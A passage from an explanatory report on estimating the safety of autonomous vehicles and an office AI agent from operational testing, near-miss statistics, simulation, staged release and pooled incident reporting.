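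Conservative Bayesian inference is a middle course. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars. Before testing, the assessor states how confident they are that the system meets its target, based for instance on how often similar systems proved free of safety faults. The method then calculates how far the cars still have to drive, assuming the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that also counts safe operation before a change as evidence, if the assessor can justify assumptions about how the new version improves on the old one.

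A simplified example shows how much the starting confidence matters. Suppose the new version has either one collision per 100,000 vehicle-years or ten. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of the lower rate becomes 95% sure after about 8,300 vehicle-years without a collision. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 32,700. Both figures are far below 300,000, partly because the example, unlike the conservative method, ignores all the rates in between.

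Much of the reduction in testing comes from the assessor's confidence before the test, so that confidence has to be justified. The old version's safety is a reason to expect the new version to be safe, but a weak one after retraining. Replaying thousands of recorded situations through both versions and finding few differences in behaviour would be stronger evidence.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

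Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a site could learn from them sooner. Road researchers use substitute measures such as time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) warns that counting events below a threshold does not by itself give the likelihood of a crash.

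Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the rate of collisions from the rate of near misses. They measure how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe, then extend that trend to the point of contact. A factory might find that its vehicles pass within 50 centimetres of somebody 1,000 times a year, within 40 centimetres 100 times, and within 30 centimetres ten times. If the number keeps falling to a tenth with every 10 centimetres closer, a vehicle would hit somebody about once in 100 years.

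There is some evidence that this works on roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that applying it to recordings of everyday driving gave collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics, and needed much less driving than a conventional test would. The European Commission's research on safety indicators is also encouraging. But neither result shows that the same measures work for factory vehicles.

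*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical. Many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers agree only that very low values indicate danger. Extreme value models also rely on assumptions about the trend that are hard to verify. In the factory example, the estimate depends on what happens in the last 30 centimetres, where there are almost no data.

More fundamentally, an accident may have a different cause from the near misses. The ten close passes a year may all be cases of late braking, and counting them would not help predict an accident in which a vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and does not brake at all. Near misses therefore best predict accidents of the same kind. A site should count near misses and also investigate the cause of each serious one.

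### Simulation and staged release

Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because Waymo has driven too few miles to measure its fatality rate directly. But human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that few people would make, such as driving off from a stopped school bus because the car might be in the way.

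In a staged release, a company first gives new software to a few vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation justifies somewhat larger exposure in the next. Staging limits the damage from a bad update, but it may not reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 10,000 vehicle-days, a two-week trial of 150 taxis has about a 19% chance of revealing it. Once 3,000 taxis have the software, the fault will appear about every three days.

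*Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conclusions of the 2024 International Workshop on Autonomous System Safety in Kraków, where 30 participants from 23 organisations discussed these methods. The participants treated safety assurance as a continuous process that continues after design. They agreed that developers need measures that give early warning, and they wanted safety frameworks to incorporate lessons from near misses. They saw over-the-air software updates as both a way to improve systems and a risk to stability and security, and called for rigorous automated testing and continuous verification of each update. They did not specify which measures to use or how much evidence is enough. The paper reports expert opinion and does not test any of the methods.

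### A site with four vehicles

A factory that runs four vehicles for a year without a collision has four vehicle-years of experience. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.75 collisions per vehicle-year, or three a year for the site. For a fleet of any size, one year without a collision cannot rule out an average of up to three a year.

Such a record is still a good way to expose a bad vehicle. If the four vehicles together averaged ten collisions a year, the chance of at least one in the first three months would be 92%. A supervised trial of that length is worth having, but the factory cannot use it to justify removing the speed limit or the safety scanner. The case for safety has to rest mainly on those safeguards, staged tests of known dangers and the supplier's evidence.

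The office agent builds up experience faster. If it sends 10,000 messages in a month and none discloses the wrong records, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of such disclosures is below about one in 3,300, but only if somebody would have noticed one. If a clerk instead checks a random sample of 300 messages and finds no fault, the upper bound is 1%, which could still mean 100 bad messages a month.

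Unlike the factory, the company can also test an update by running last month's messages through the new version overnight with sending switched off. A clerk then reads only the replies that differ in substance from the old version's. This should catch many unwanted changes in routine work. It gives less protection against fraudsters, who can write a new kind of message the next day.

Shared reporting would help small sites most with faults that are rare at any one of them. If 500 factories with four vehicles each pooled their records, they would collect 2,000 vehicle-years of records a year. A fault that appears once in 1,000 vehicle-years would turn up about twice a year in the pool, but only once in 250 years at a single factory. Once one site reported the fault, the others could test for it the same week. Showing that there is fewer than one collision per 100,000 vehicle-years would still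 take the pool 150 years.

Factories contributing to the pool would have to report accidents, near misses, hours of operation, the software version and conditions such as lighting and floor surface. Otherwise a site could not tell whether another factory had no accidents because its vehicle was safer, its building was easier or its vehicle was rarely used. Similarly, IIHS could calculate a robotaxi crash rate only for Waymo, because American rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published its mileage.
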